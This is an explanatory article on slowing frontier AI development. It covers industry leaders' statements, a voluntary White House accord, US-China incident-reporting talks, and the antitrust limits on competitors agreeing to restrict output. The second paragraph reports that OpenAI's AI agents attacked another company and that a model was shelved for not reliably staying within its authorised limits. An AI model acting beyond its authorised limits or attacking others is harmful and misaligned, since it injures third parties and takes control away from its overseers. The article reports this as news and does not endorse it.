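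In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

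OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its AI agents attacked another company, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Companies sometimes stop when their own systems misbehave, since they suffer much of the harm themselves, but they have less reason to stop when the danger falls mainly on others. This may be why OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules, which would bind its competitors too.

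President Trump has refused to slow the industry, saying in September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on chips, robots or factories. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

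The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both would help if the two countries ever negotiated a cap, but so far they have agreed only to talk. Semafor called *AI 2040* a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and self-interest. Neither government did anything that autumn that answered this criticism.

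### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Competition law limits what companies could agree to among themselves without their governments. In the United States, competitors who agree to restrict output can face criminal charges, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to ten years for its managers. The European Union can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales.

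A good motive is not much of a defence in competition law. American engineers once argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. That agreement held back a technology, though the delay was harmful rather than protective.

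Robot makers who agreed to cap their yearly output would therefore be taking a serious legal risk, as would AI companies that agreed to delay their next models. Amodei's call for industry coordination faces this problem. An agreement to share safety research or admit outside evaluators is much safer, because courts would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law that limits all of them.

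Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle. Congress could exempt a safety agreement, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-approved voluntary agreements. States have even more freedom to make agreements themselves. In 1981 an American appeals court refused to hear an antitrust case against OPEC because it would have had to judge the decisions of foreign governments. The United States and China could lawfully agree to cap the number of robots, even though their robot makers could be prosecuted for making the same deal on their own.
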